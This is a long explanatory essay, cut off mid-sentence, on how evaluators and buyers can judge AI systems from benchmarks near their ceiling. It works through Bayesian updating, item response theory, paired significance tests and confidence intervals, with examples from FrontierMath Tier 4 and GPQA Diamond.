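# How overseers infer the quality of AI systems from saturated benchmarks

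## What an overseer wants to know and what a saturated benchmark shows

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, on which people compare AI systems. A response passes or fails according to an answer key, which is either a reference answer or an automatic test, and a system's score is usually the share of items it passes. Developers publish these scores when they release a system, and buyers read them before choosing one. Governments use them too. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in the slides to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, point to Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which governs when a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk, and to Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute.

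An overseer (economists say "principal") is anyone who must judge a system from its results, such as an evaluator, a regulator, a buyer or the developer. The overseer cares about quality, an unobserved property such as capability, reliability or safety. They have to infer it from a signal, an observed result that depends partly on quality and partly on other things.

FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, offers a small example of the difference. Under the scoring rule in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a correct answer to a problem in the hardest group earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing answer earns 0. When Epoch AI launched that group in July 2025, AI systems had between them solved three of its problems. Their solutions relied on correct assumptions that the systems had not properly justified, according to henry (2026),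 in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Each solution still earned the full point. A mathematician who read the working would have seen the missing justification, which the score did not reflect.

### Five systems between 93% and 96%

Suppose an overseer must choose among five systems that score between 93% and 96% on the same test. OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 release, *GPT-6 Astra*, provides a real example. It compares GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and with rivals from Anthropic and Google on several tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that experts wrote and reviewed. The table gives the five highest GPQA Diamond scores, beside the same systems' results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests.

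| System | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Intelligence Index (v4.1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.0% | 57.9% | 61.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 95.3% | 19.1% | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 94.6% | 37.3% | 60.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 93.7% | 55.8% | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 93.7% | 52.6% | 63.1 |

On GPQA Diamond, 2.3 points separate the first system from the last. On Terminal-Bench, the gap among the same five is almost 39 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash drops from second place to last. The two Anthropic systems, which tie for last on GPQA Diamond, lead on the index. These differences don't prove the GPQA Diamond order wrong, because the three columns measure different things and OpenAI, which had a product to sell, compiled them all. But an overseer who chose the second-ranked system on GPQA Diamond for coding work would have chosen badly.

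### Three questions, one score

An overseer might want to know which system is better, whether a system is good enough to use, or whether it lacks some dangerous capability. People try to answer all three questions from the same benchmark score. A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score it allows in practice, which can be below 100% if the answer key contains errors. This ceiling interferes with each answer differently.

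To rank systems, an overseer needs items that some of them pass and others fail. An item that all five pass adds the same point to every score, even if one of the systems could answer much harder questions. The five systems fail 4.0%, 4.7%, 5.4%, 6.3% and 6.3% of the items. If no two of them ever failed the same item, 26.7% of the test would help to rank them. If their failures overlap as much as possible, so that the other four also fail every item the best system fails, only 2.3% helps. The other items, at least 73% of the test and perhaps nearly 98%, don't affect the ranking.

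An overseer who asks which system is better also has to specify at what. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by field. Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and holds the record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 leads Astra in software engineering, 167 to 164. Which system an overseer should prefer depends on the work, and more precise scores would not change that.

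A system is good enough if it meets the user's requirement, so it does not matter whether several systems tie. A company that wants first drafts of answers to science questions, for a chemist to check, may tolerate seven errors in a hundred. If its questions resemble those in GPQA Diamond, all five systems qualify and the company can choose on price. The benchmark's ceiling becomes a problem when the requirement is above it. For a job that allows one error in a thousand, an overseer must distinguish 99% accuracy from 99.9%, which is not possible with a test whose last few misses may be faults in the answer key.

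The company also has to be right that its questions resemble the test. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, said on the organisation's podcast that systems which do well on GPQA Diamond surely do well on similar questions. That is a much narrower claim than the popular one that they can do PhD-level science. The software around a model, known as a harness, can also affect the score. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently systems pick up new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI maintains that the settings behind its higher score better match real-world performance. A buyer would have to find out which setup is closer to its own.

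When a test measures a dangerous capability, the overseer hopes for a low score, which on a well-run test can support a rule-out, the conclusion that the system lacks the capability. A score at the ceiling can't support a rule-out, because it sets no upper limit on what the system can do. If the test is sound, it shows that the system can do at least what the items require.

Astra has saturated ExploitBench, which measures whether a system can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. With production safeguards switched off, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to the older vulnerabilities might have affected these results, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol 5.5%. Astra looked moderately stronger than Sol on the first version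 but succeeded about seven times as often on the second. Expert assessors also found that Astra could use previously unknown vulnerabilities to run code of its choosing in hardened browsers, a skill that a test built on known vulnerabilities does not measure. OpenAI rates Astra as meeting the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its risk policy.

### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when the top systems perform too similarly for statistics to separate them reliably and their scores are approaching the ceiling. If the top systems are indistinguishable but their scores are not near the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

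A stagnated benchmark may come to separate the top systems again. Those systems still have room to score higher, and their scores could be close together because all current models share a limit, because the test is noisy or insensitive, or because of some artifact in the items. Akhtar and Reuel give ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, as a case where stagnation ended after a breakthrough in how developers build systems. In September 2026, OpenAI listed five systems on ARC-AGI-1, all scoring between 97.5% and 98.5%, so the benchmark now looks saturated.

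In practice the line is hard to draw, because evaluators rarely know where the ceiling is. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score any system has achieved as a stand-in. The leading system is then always at the ceiling, and their index mainly measures how close together the top scores are. They acknowledge that a benchmark can rate high on the index even when the systems' scores are low in absolute terms. Anyone who reads that a benchmark is "highly saturated" on this index should therefore check how high the scores are.

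Reaching human level is different from saturation. Akhtar and colleagues leave it out of their definition, arguing that human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and that systems can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another. Results on ARC-AGI-3 support that choice. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels, and OpenAI writes that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. But the same announcement gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.2%. Even allowing for the favourable harness, a test on which two leading systems differ by 70 points can still separate them.

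Saturation alone doesn't show that AI has solved a task, because high scores cannot establish that the benchmark is valid. Akhtar and colleagues argue that if a benchmark is valid, its task can count as solved once the benchmark saturates. They consider saturation neutral in itself, and a problem only where it does not reflect mastery. Akhtar and Reuel regard saturation on a benchmark with known validity faults as the worst case, since it creates "false confidence" that a question about capability is settled.

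Burnham took a more positive view on the Epoch AI podcast, arguing that even a benchmark on which systems score 100% at release is worth having, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. He is right when an overseer needs to check whether a system meets a requirement, but such a benchmark helps much less with choosing between two systems that both score 100%.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 to September 2026

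Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 because older mathematics tests no longer separated the leading systems. At first, those systems solved less than 2% of the new test. In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, which has 50 problems. Most of the problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks on a short research project and then condensed the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some problems for decades. When Tier 4 appeared on 11 July 2025, henry reports, the best score was about 5%.

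GPT-5.2 Pro then raised the record from 19% to 31%, solving 15 of the 48 private problems, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original set with a corrected one of 43 problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the new set and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. By September, Astra had scored 97.6%.

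The first and last figures are not strictly comparable because the problems changed in between. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, also measured the 97.6% itself. The change is still large, since scores rose from nearly zero to nearly 100% in fourteen months.

Tier 4 has only 43 problems, so each one moves the scores a good deal. Two are public, and Epoch AI normally scores systems on the other 41. A score of 97.6% means 40 of those 41 were solved. Each problem is worth 2.4 points, slightly more than the entire gap between the five systems on GPQA Diamond. henry gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2% on Tier 4 and OpenAI gives it 87.8%, a difference of one problem.

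Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September, after Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. This count was cumulative, so it included every problem that any system had solved on any attempt. Tier 4 is less clearly saturated under the definition from Akhtar and colleagues, because the five highest scores that OpenAI lists range from 97.6% to 73.2%, a difference of ten problems. Tier 4 can show little further improvement in Astra, but an overseer could still use it to distinguish Astra from the fifth system.

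Harder mathematics tests already exist. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and asked systems to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem, despite its near-perfect score on Tier 4.

An even newer test comes from First Proof (2026), a project that gives AI systems research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages and has mathematicians grade the answers. In its October 2026 results, Astra on its own solved 7 of 10 problems. ProofCouncil, a harness that runs on Astra, solved 9, and an entry built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. Each problem was solved by at least one system, so by the count that Epoch AI applied to Tier 4, this batch was fully solved on the day the results came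 out, even though the entrants' scores ranged from 0 to 9.

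## How far a good result should change belief, and why the ceiling weakens it

An overseer usually expects something of a system before its results arrive, perhaps because an earlier version did well. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change that expectation. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Suppose a hospital puts the odds that a new system is reliable enough to summarise patient records at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The system then passes a trial that 80% of reliable systems and 20% of unreliable ones would pass. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. If 76% of unreliable systems would pass instead of 20%, the ratio is only 1.05, and the probability rises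 only to 26%. A pass is weaker evidence the more often a worse system would also pass, and on a saturated benchmark a somewhat worse system passes almost as often as a better one.

### Shrinkage

Odds suit a choice between two hypotheses. Often the overseer wants an estimate on a scale instead. Let quality be the average score that a system would get over many tests of the same kind. If the overseer's prior beliefs about quality and the noise in the score both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule reduces to

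estimate = prior mean + w × (score − prior mean)

Here w is the quality variance divided by the sum of the quality variance and the noise variance. The quality variance measures how uncertain the overseer was about quality before the test. The noise variance measures how much the score would vary if the same system took many tests like this one.

Suppose the overseer expects a quality of 80, and the standard deviations of quality and noise are both 5. Then w = 25/(25 + 25) = 0.5. A score of 96 is 16 points above expectation, so the overseer should raise the estimate by half of that, to 88. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it moves the estimate from the observed score back towards what the overseer expected before the test. This noise level is realistic for a short test. If a system solves 80% of a large pool of questions, its scores on random sets of 64 would have a standard deviation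 of 5 points.

A score should get more weight when it has less noise. For the same score of 96, if the noise had a standard deviation of 2.5, w would be 0.8 and the estimate 92.8. If it had a standard deviation of 10, w would be 0.2 and the estimate 83.2.

Test theorists call w reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook that applies test theory to AI, gives a formula for how reliability grows with test length. A 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 if extended to 100 items of the same kind, and 0.94 if extended to 200. In the example above, doubling the test's length would raise w from 0.5 to 0.67 and the estimate from 88 to 90.7.

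The estimate can fall outside the range between the expectation and the score. Chambers and Healy, in *Updating Toward the Signal*, prove that it stays within that range if quality and noise both have symmetric, single-peaked distributions and the noise does not depend on quality. They also show that without restrictions on the distributions, any combination of expectation, score and estimate is possible. Suppose an overseer knows that a system is one of two equally likely versions, with qualities of 70 and 90. The expectation is again 80. With a noise of 5 points, a score of 84 raises the estimate to 89, above the score, because a system at 90 is about 25 times as likely to produce that score as a system at 70.

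A ceiling breaks the symmetry condition. A system with a quality of 96 can score at most 4 points too high but much more than 4 points too low. The normal formula doesn't account for this, and with a noise of 5 points it gives such a system a 21% chance of scoring above 100. The formula is still a good guide in the middle of the scale, but near the top an overseer does better to count right and wrong answers directly.

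### When a higher score is better news

*Good News and Bad News*, by the economist Milgrom (1981), shows when one result is better news than another whatever the overseer believed beforehand, without assuming a normal distribution. Milgrom calls result x more favourable than result y if x leads to a more optimistic belief than y from any starting belief that leaves some doubt. For every level of quality, the chance that the system exceeds it must be at least as high after x as after y, and for some level it must be higher.

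Milgrom proved that x is more favourable than y if and only if

f(x | higher) / f(x | lower) > f(y | higher) / f(y | lower)

for every pair of a higher and a lower quality, where f(x | higher) is the probability of x from a system of the higher quality. Half of the proof is short. An overseer who thinks two qualities equally likely has even odds, so the odds after the result equal the likelihood ratio. For that overseer, x can be better news than y only if its ratio is larger.

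Scores have the monotone likelihood ratio property if this inequality holds whenever x is a higher score than y. Scores with normally distributed noise have the property. So does the number of correct answers on a test, as long as better systems are more likely to answer each item correctly and the answers are independent. On a faulty test the property can fail, and a higher score can then reduce expected quality.

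Where the property holds, two overseers who disagree about a system will still agree that 97% is better news than 95%. Milgrom extends this to ranges, so learning only that a score was between 95% and 100% is better news than learning that it was between 90% and 95%. Neither result determines how much better the news is.

Milgrom also defines neutral news, a result that systems of every quality are equally likely to produce, and which therefore leaves beliefs unchanged. Good news is a result that better systems are more likely to produce. His example is a period without failure in a system whose failure rate is unknown. A correct answer on a sound test is always good news, but it is close to neutral when all the candidate systems solve the item nearly every time.

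Good news can lead to a more cautious choice, as Bonanno (1988) shows in *Can Good News Lead to a More Pessimistic Choice of Action?* with an adapted version of Milgrom's definition of good news. Suppose an office is deciding whether a person should check a system's work. Checking gains little if the system is poor, because nobody will rely on it, and wastes effort if the system is excellent. It gains most if the system is middling, because people will rely on it and it will make mistakes. A result that makes "poor" less likely and "middling" more likely is good news about quality and also a reason to add the check. Such a result has to be more probable from a middling system than from an excellent one, so Milgrom's stricter definition excludes it.

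### Telling 99% from 95%

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a system solves 99% of items of a certain kind or only 95%. The difference matters because the weaker system makes five times as many errors. Each success multiplies the odds that the system is the better one by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. An overseer who starts at even odds needs 73 successes in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1, and a system that solves 99% of items has only a 48% chance of 73 straight successes. A sceptical overseer who starts at odds of 1 to 4 needs 107 in a row to reach the same 20 to 1.

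A failure is five times as likely from the weaker system, so each failure divides the odds that the overseer is testing the stronger one by 5 and cancels the evidence from about 39 successes. After a test of 100 items, an overseer who started from even odds should end up as follows.

| Correct out of 100 | Odds that the system is the 99% one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 62 to 1 for |
| 99 | 12 to 1 for |
| 98 | 2.3 to 1 for |
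| 97 | 2.3 to 1 against |
| 96 | 12 to 1 against |
| 95 | 62 to 1 against |

Five answers change the odds by a factor of about 3,800. Near the ceiling, most of the evidence comes from the failures, and there are very few of them. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems on FrontierMath Tier 4. The 40 successes multiply the odds between these two hypotheses by 5.2 and the single failure divides them by 5, so the overseer's odds barely change.

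Systems in the middle of the scale can be told apart with far fewer items than systems near the ceiling. If a system solves either 60% or 40% of items, each success multiplies the odds that it is the 60% system by 1.5, so 8 in a row are enough to raise even odds above 20 to 1. Each failure divides the odds by 1.5, cancelling one success.

This comparison makes the ceiling look somewhat worse than it is, because 60% and 40% are 20 points apart and 99% and 95% only 4. A gap of 4 points is easier to detect near the top. If the system really solves 99% of items, an overseer needs about 120 of them, on average, for the evidence to favour 99% over 95% by 20 to 1. Favouring 52% over 48% by as much takes about 940, because scores in the middle are much noisier. The ceiling is a problem because systems that differ greatly in ability end up only a few points apart there. Showing this requires measuring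 ability on a scale other than the percentage of correct answers.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists and educational testers developed for human examinations, places test-takers and items on a common scale. Each system has an ability and each item has a difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability p that a system solves an item depends only on the difference between them:

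p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is 2 units higher has an 88% chance. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point is a convention. Choi (2026) points out in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* that analysts usually put zero at the average of the test-takers they used to calibrate the items. An ability of zero therefore describes where a test-taker ranks in that group, not what it can do. Systems that took different benchmarks do not automatically share a scale.

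An item's information is how much one response to it sharpens the estimate of ability. It equals the squared slope of the curve relating ability to the chance of success, p, divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. In the Rasch model, the slope and the variance are both p(1 − p), so the information is also p(1 − p). As p approaches 1, answers become less noisy, but the squared slope shrinks faster than the variance, so the information falls toward zero.

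| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Information per item | Items needed to match 100 at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 1,415 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 3,760 |

If the answers are independent, information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items that a system solves half the time give a standard error of 0.2. A hundred items that it solves about 98% of the time give a standard error of 0.75, and an evaluator would need about 14 times as many of them to reach 0.2. Truong and Koyejo advise that a question a model gets right 99% of the time provides almost no information about its ability. A failure on such a question would provide a good deal, as the odds above show,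 but it happens once in a hundred attempts, and information is an average over both outcomes.

On the log-odds ability scale, success rates of 99% and 95% are 1.65 units apart, about the same distance as 70% and 30%. But it takes 73 successes in a row to favour 99% over 95% by 20 to 1, compared with 4 to favour 70% over 30% by the same odds.

The ceiling also lowers w, the weight an overseer should give a score. Suppose a group of systems averages 60% on a 100-item test, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. The noise in each score is about 4.9 points, so w is 0.51. Now suppose every system improves by the same amount on the ability scale, until the average is 95%. The systems still differ in ability as much as before, but the standard deviation of their success rates falls to only 1 point. The noise falls proportionally less, to about 2.2 points, so w drops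 to 0.17. If one system now scores 3 points above the group's average, the overseer should estimate that its true success rate is about half a point above average.

Truong and Koyejo prove that under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability that the responses provide, so it makes no difference which items a system failed. If two systems get the same score on the same items, the test gives no evidence that one is more able than the other. This no longer holds if some items separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others do. A common extension of the model gives each item a discrimination, a, which sets how steep its curve is, and the item's information becomes a²p(1 − p). Under that extension, a plain percentage loses information, because a success on an item with higher discrimination should count for more.

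### Perfect scores

When a system solves every item, there are no failures to limit the estimate of its ability. In the Rasch model, the probability of a perfect score keeps rising with ability, so the ability that best fits the data is infinite. Any finite estimate has to come from the analyst's prior belief or choice of scale.

Choi uses a scale from 0, where a person could do none of the tasks in a domain, to 1, where they could do all of them. He reanalysed people's answers to questions from the Law School Admission Test, the American entrance exam for law schools. The same perfect score gave an estimate of 67%, 75% or 100% mastery, depending on the estimation method. No statistical model can separate test-takers who gave identical answers, whatever scale it uses. In three simulations, Choi found no gain in accuracy from his bounded scale over ordinary item response theory.

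An overseer should therefore give different quality estimates to two systems with perfect scores on the same test only if the overseer expected them to differ beforehand. That reasoning is legitimate, but the test adds no information to the comparison.

### How much information real benchmarks have left

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) computes item information for HellaSwag, a test in which systems pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Items provide the most information when their difficulty is close to the ability of the model under test. Higher discrimination adds a lot of information when difficulty and ability are close, and little when they are far apart. This pattern follows from the formula, so it does not test the theory independently. But it indicates that making items more discriminating is no substitute for finding harder ones.

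*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analysed the answers of 12 language models to 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. Its item response model gives each item a difficulty, a discrimination, a chance of success by guessing and an upper limit on success that can be below 100%. For a language model of median ability, 44% of the items provided practically no information (below 0.0001). The share was 88% for the strongest model and 70% for the weakest.

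Those figures treat each item's estimated difficulty as exact. When Mandujano Reyes averaged over the uncertainty about difficulty, the share for the strongest model fell from 88% to 6.5%. It fell so far because each difficulty is estimated from at most twelve answers. If all twelve models solve an item, it must be easy for them, but the data don't show how easy, and the average includes the chance that its difficulty is close to the strongest model's ability. The 88% is therefore not a reliable count of dead items. The 6.5% doesn't show that the remaining items are useful, because the cutoff is very low. In the Rasch model, even a poor item that a system solves 98.2% of the time provides more than 170 times the information set as the cutoff. The models in the data also include small open ones from 2023, so more of these items would presumably be too easy for today's leading systems.

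Safety benchmarks have a similar structure. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that most items in AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio provide little information, and that a small number with high discrimination provide most of it. These estimates are for a model of median ability, so the ceiling for top systems cannot fully explain the pattern, and many of these items must separate models poorly at any level of ability. In SimpleSafety, by contrast, models answer most items safely and information is spread more evenly across items, so an evaluator cannot rely on a small set of strong ones.

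### Esposito and Zhang's model of a decaying benchmark

If the informative items are the ones near the ability of the leading systems, somebody has to keep writing new ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build an economic model of that process. In their model,

score = quality + bias + noise / validity

The bias is any predictable gap between score and quality, such as one caused by contamination or training aimed at the test. Validity is a weighted sum of the items' discriminating power. An item has the most discriminating power when its difficulty matches the capability of frontier systems, and it has less the harder or easier it is than that. It also loses power as it becomes predictable to developers or their systems.

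As in item response theory, a problem provides little information about a system's ability if it is too easy or too hard. Astra solved 97.6% of Tier 4 but only 3% of the open Erdős conjectures. If the problems within each set were equally difficult, the Rasch formula would give 0.023 units of information per problem for Tier 4 and 0.029 for the conjectures, each about a tenth of the maximum. In Esposito and Zhang's terms, Astra's capability lies in the gap between the two tests.

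Their equation can be used in the shrinkage formula. In the earlier example, the prior mean is 80, the prior and the noise each have a standard deviation of 5, and the score is 96. Assuming no bias, the estimate is 88 when validity is 1. If validity falls to one half, the standard deviation of the noise doubles to 10 and the estimate drops to 83.2.

The direction of that effect is plausible, but its size is unreliable. In this model, with fixed weights, losing half of a set of equally good items halves validity and so quadruples the noise variance. In standard test theory, the same loss only doubles the noise variance, and the estimate would be 85.3.

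Esposito and Zhang's five propositions all follow from the model's assumptions, so they could be wrong about actual benchmarks if those assumptions are wrong.

| Proposition | Assumption behind it | New data in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Scores become less precise as validity falls | Noise is divided by validity | None |
| As systems improve, easy items contribute less and the remaining signal lies near the frontier | Discriminating power peaks where difficulty equals frontier capability | None |
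| Replacing informative items becomes more expensive | Items cost more the harder they are, at an increasing rate | Pay data, indirectly |
| Private producers invest too little in validity | They capture only part of its value to society | None |
| Firms try to steer benchmarks towards their strengths | Scores bring rewards, and effort can shift an item's weight | None |

The proposition about easy items has the best outside support, because item response theory, which testers have used for decades, leads to the same conclusion. Esposito and Zhang also cite the history of language benchmarks such as SuperGLUE, on which systems reached superhuman scores within eighteen months of its release. But their proof shows only that old, easy items lose value, not that a given benchmark has any items near the frontier to replace them.

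The proposition about cost requires very little deduction. An informative item must be about as hard as the frontier systems can manage, and harder items are assumed to cost more, so informative items become more expensive as systems improve.

An extension of the model tracks a benchmark's validity over time. The benchmark loses some validity in each period, faster if systems improve quickly or its items are exposed, and regains some through investment and access to expert writers. Publishing the live items speeds up the loss, while publishing the procedures, such as who writes the items and how the organisers check for leaks, supports renewal by making the organisers more accountable. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping the items secret and publishing the procedures. Here too, they assume the direction of each effect and don't measure its size.

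The paper's only new evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. The data come from micro1, a Silicon Valley company that recruits and vets professionals for AI training and evaluation work. On average, these people earned 15% to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. After Esposito and Zhang controlled for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

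These figures suggest that expert judgement on difficult tasks is scarce. They don't show that the tasks produced benchmark items, that those items would separate leading AI systems, or that costs have risen as systems improved. The difficulty measure depends partly on how long people took and how much the quality of their work varied, which may have little to do with what is hard for an AI system. micro1 also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it supplies the kind of labour that the paper describes as scarce and undervalued.

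The Tier 4 problems took weeks of expert work, which gives the cost assumption some support. The Erdős conjectures are evidence against it, because they are harder for Astra and nobody had to write them for the test. Mathematics may be unusual in having a stock of existing hard questions whose answers a machine can verify. Esposito and Zhang's assumption seems more likely to hold in medicine or law, where experts can disagree about the right answer.

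## Whether the top systems can be told apart

Suppose one system scores 95% on a 500-item test and another scores 93%. Before concluding that the first is better, an overseer needs to know how much the scores would change on a different set of 500 similar items. For a score p on n independent items, the usual measure is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives a standard error of 0.97 points for the score of 95% and 1.14 points for the score of 93%. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.97² + 1.14²), or 1.5 points.

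Evaluators usually call a gap statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good systems would differ by more than that only 5% of the time. The 2-point gap is 1.33 standard errors, so it is not significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.9 points, which means the lower-scoring system could be slightly better than the other or almost 5 points worse. At this score level, a 2-point gap would be significant only on a test of about 1,080 items or more.

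The first and last of the five systems in OpenAI's table are 2.3 points apart on GPQA Diamond. The benchmark has 198 questions, so that gap has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the published percentages alone are not enough for an overseer to tell even those two systems apart.

### Comparing systems item by item

The formula for the difference assumes that the two systems took different tests. When both answer the same items, an evaluator can get a more precise result by comparing them item by item. Items that both systems pass or both fail cancel out, leaving only those on which they disagree. McNemar's test treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss and gives the probability (the p-value) of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

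In the example, the better-scoring system fails 25 items and the other fails 35. The result depends on how many of these failures they share.

| Items both systems fail | Disagreements won by each | Standard error of the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (about what chance would give) | 33 and 23 | 1.5 points | 0.23 |
| 15 | 20 and 10 | 1.1 points | 0.10 |
| 20 | 15 and 5 | 0.9 points | 0.04 |
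| 25 | 10 and 0 | 0.6 points | 0.002 |

In every row, one system scores 95% and the other 93%. The gap is significant at the 5% level if both systems fail at least 20 of the same items, and otherwise it is not. An overseer therefore needs the item-by-item results, which a table of percentages does not contain.

In practice, failures usually overlap more than chance would predict. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that models with similar overall accuracy tend to perform similarly on individual questions. It describes two kinds of noise. Data noise comes from drawing one set of questions rather than another equally good one, and prediction noise comes from the same model giving different answers to the same question. Comparing systems on the same questions reduces data noise. To reduce prediction noise, an evaluator has to run each system several times and average the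 results.

Both methods also assume that questions are independent. Questions about the same passage or subject often are not, and then a test provides less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the nine pairs of neighbouring systems in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects. Four pairs were too close for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number rose to six when the analysis allowed for similarities among questions in the same subject.

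### Error bars near 100%

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score relies on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation on small tests, especially when scores are near the ceiling. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out two failures. If a system solves every item, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as though the system could never fail. If it solves nearly every item, the interval extends past 100%. On a 100-item test, this happens at scores from 97% to 99%.

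Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests of 3 to 100 items, for systems whose true accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. Even with 100 items, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, averaged over all levels of accuracy. But if a system's true accuracy is 99%, a normal 95% interval from a 100-item test contains it only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such tests end in a perfect score, which produces an interval with no width.

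For a single pass rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using the standard error that a system of that accuracy would have. The Bayesian interval is calculated by treating every accuracy as equally likely, updating on the test results, and taking the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. For a system with a true accuracy of 99%, the Wilson interval from a 100-item test contains the true value 92% of the time, short of 95% but far better than 63%.

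The difference is easy to see on FrontierMath Tier 4, where Astra solved 40 of 41 problems.

| Method | 95% interval for 40 of 41 | 95% interval for 41 of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 92.8% to 102.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 87.4% to 99.6% | 91.4% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 87.4% to 99.4% | 91.6% to 99.9% |

To estimate the difference between two systems that took the same test, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. In later simulations with samples of 15 to 100 items, Arawjo (2026, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*) found that the simpler Bonett–Price interval was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster to compute. It adds one imaginary disagreement in each system's favour before applying the usual formula. If two systems both solve all 41 problems, the usual formula alone gives a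 difference of exactly zero with no uncertainty, while the Bonett–Price interval allows a difference of up to 6.4 percentage points in either direction.

Arawjo also warns against using the bootstrap on tests with fewer than 100 items. This popular method estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results. On paired pass-or-fail data, none of the bootstrap intervals in the simulations reached their stated coverage, even with 100 items. The bootstrap also can't estimate the uncertainty of a perfect score, since every resample of 41 successes is another 41 successes.

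### The study of 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* applies the idea of a standard error to 60 benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 documents in which major developers reported evaluations between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and usable leaderboard data. They then added some from highly cited papers and others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. The final set ranged from 1 to 114 months old. Because this procedure favours widely used benchmarks, the results may not apply to obscure ones.

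For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the first and fifth systems by the standard error of that gap, and converted the result, R, into a saturation index:

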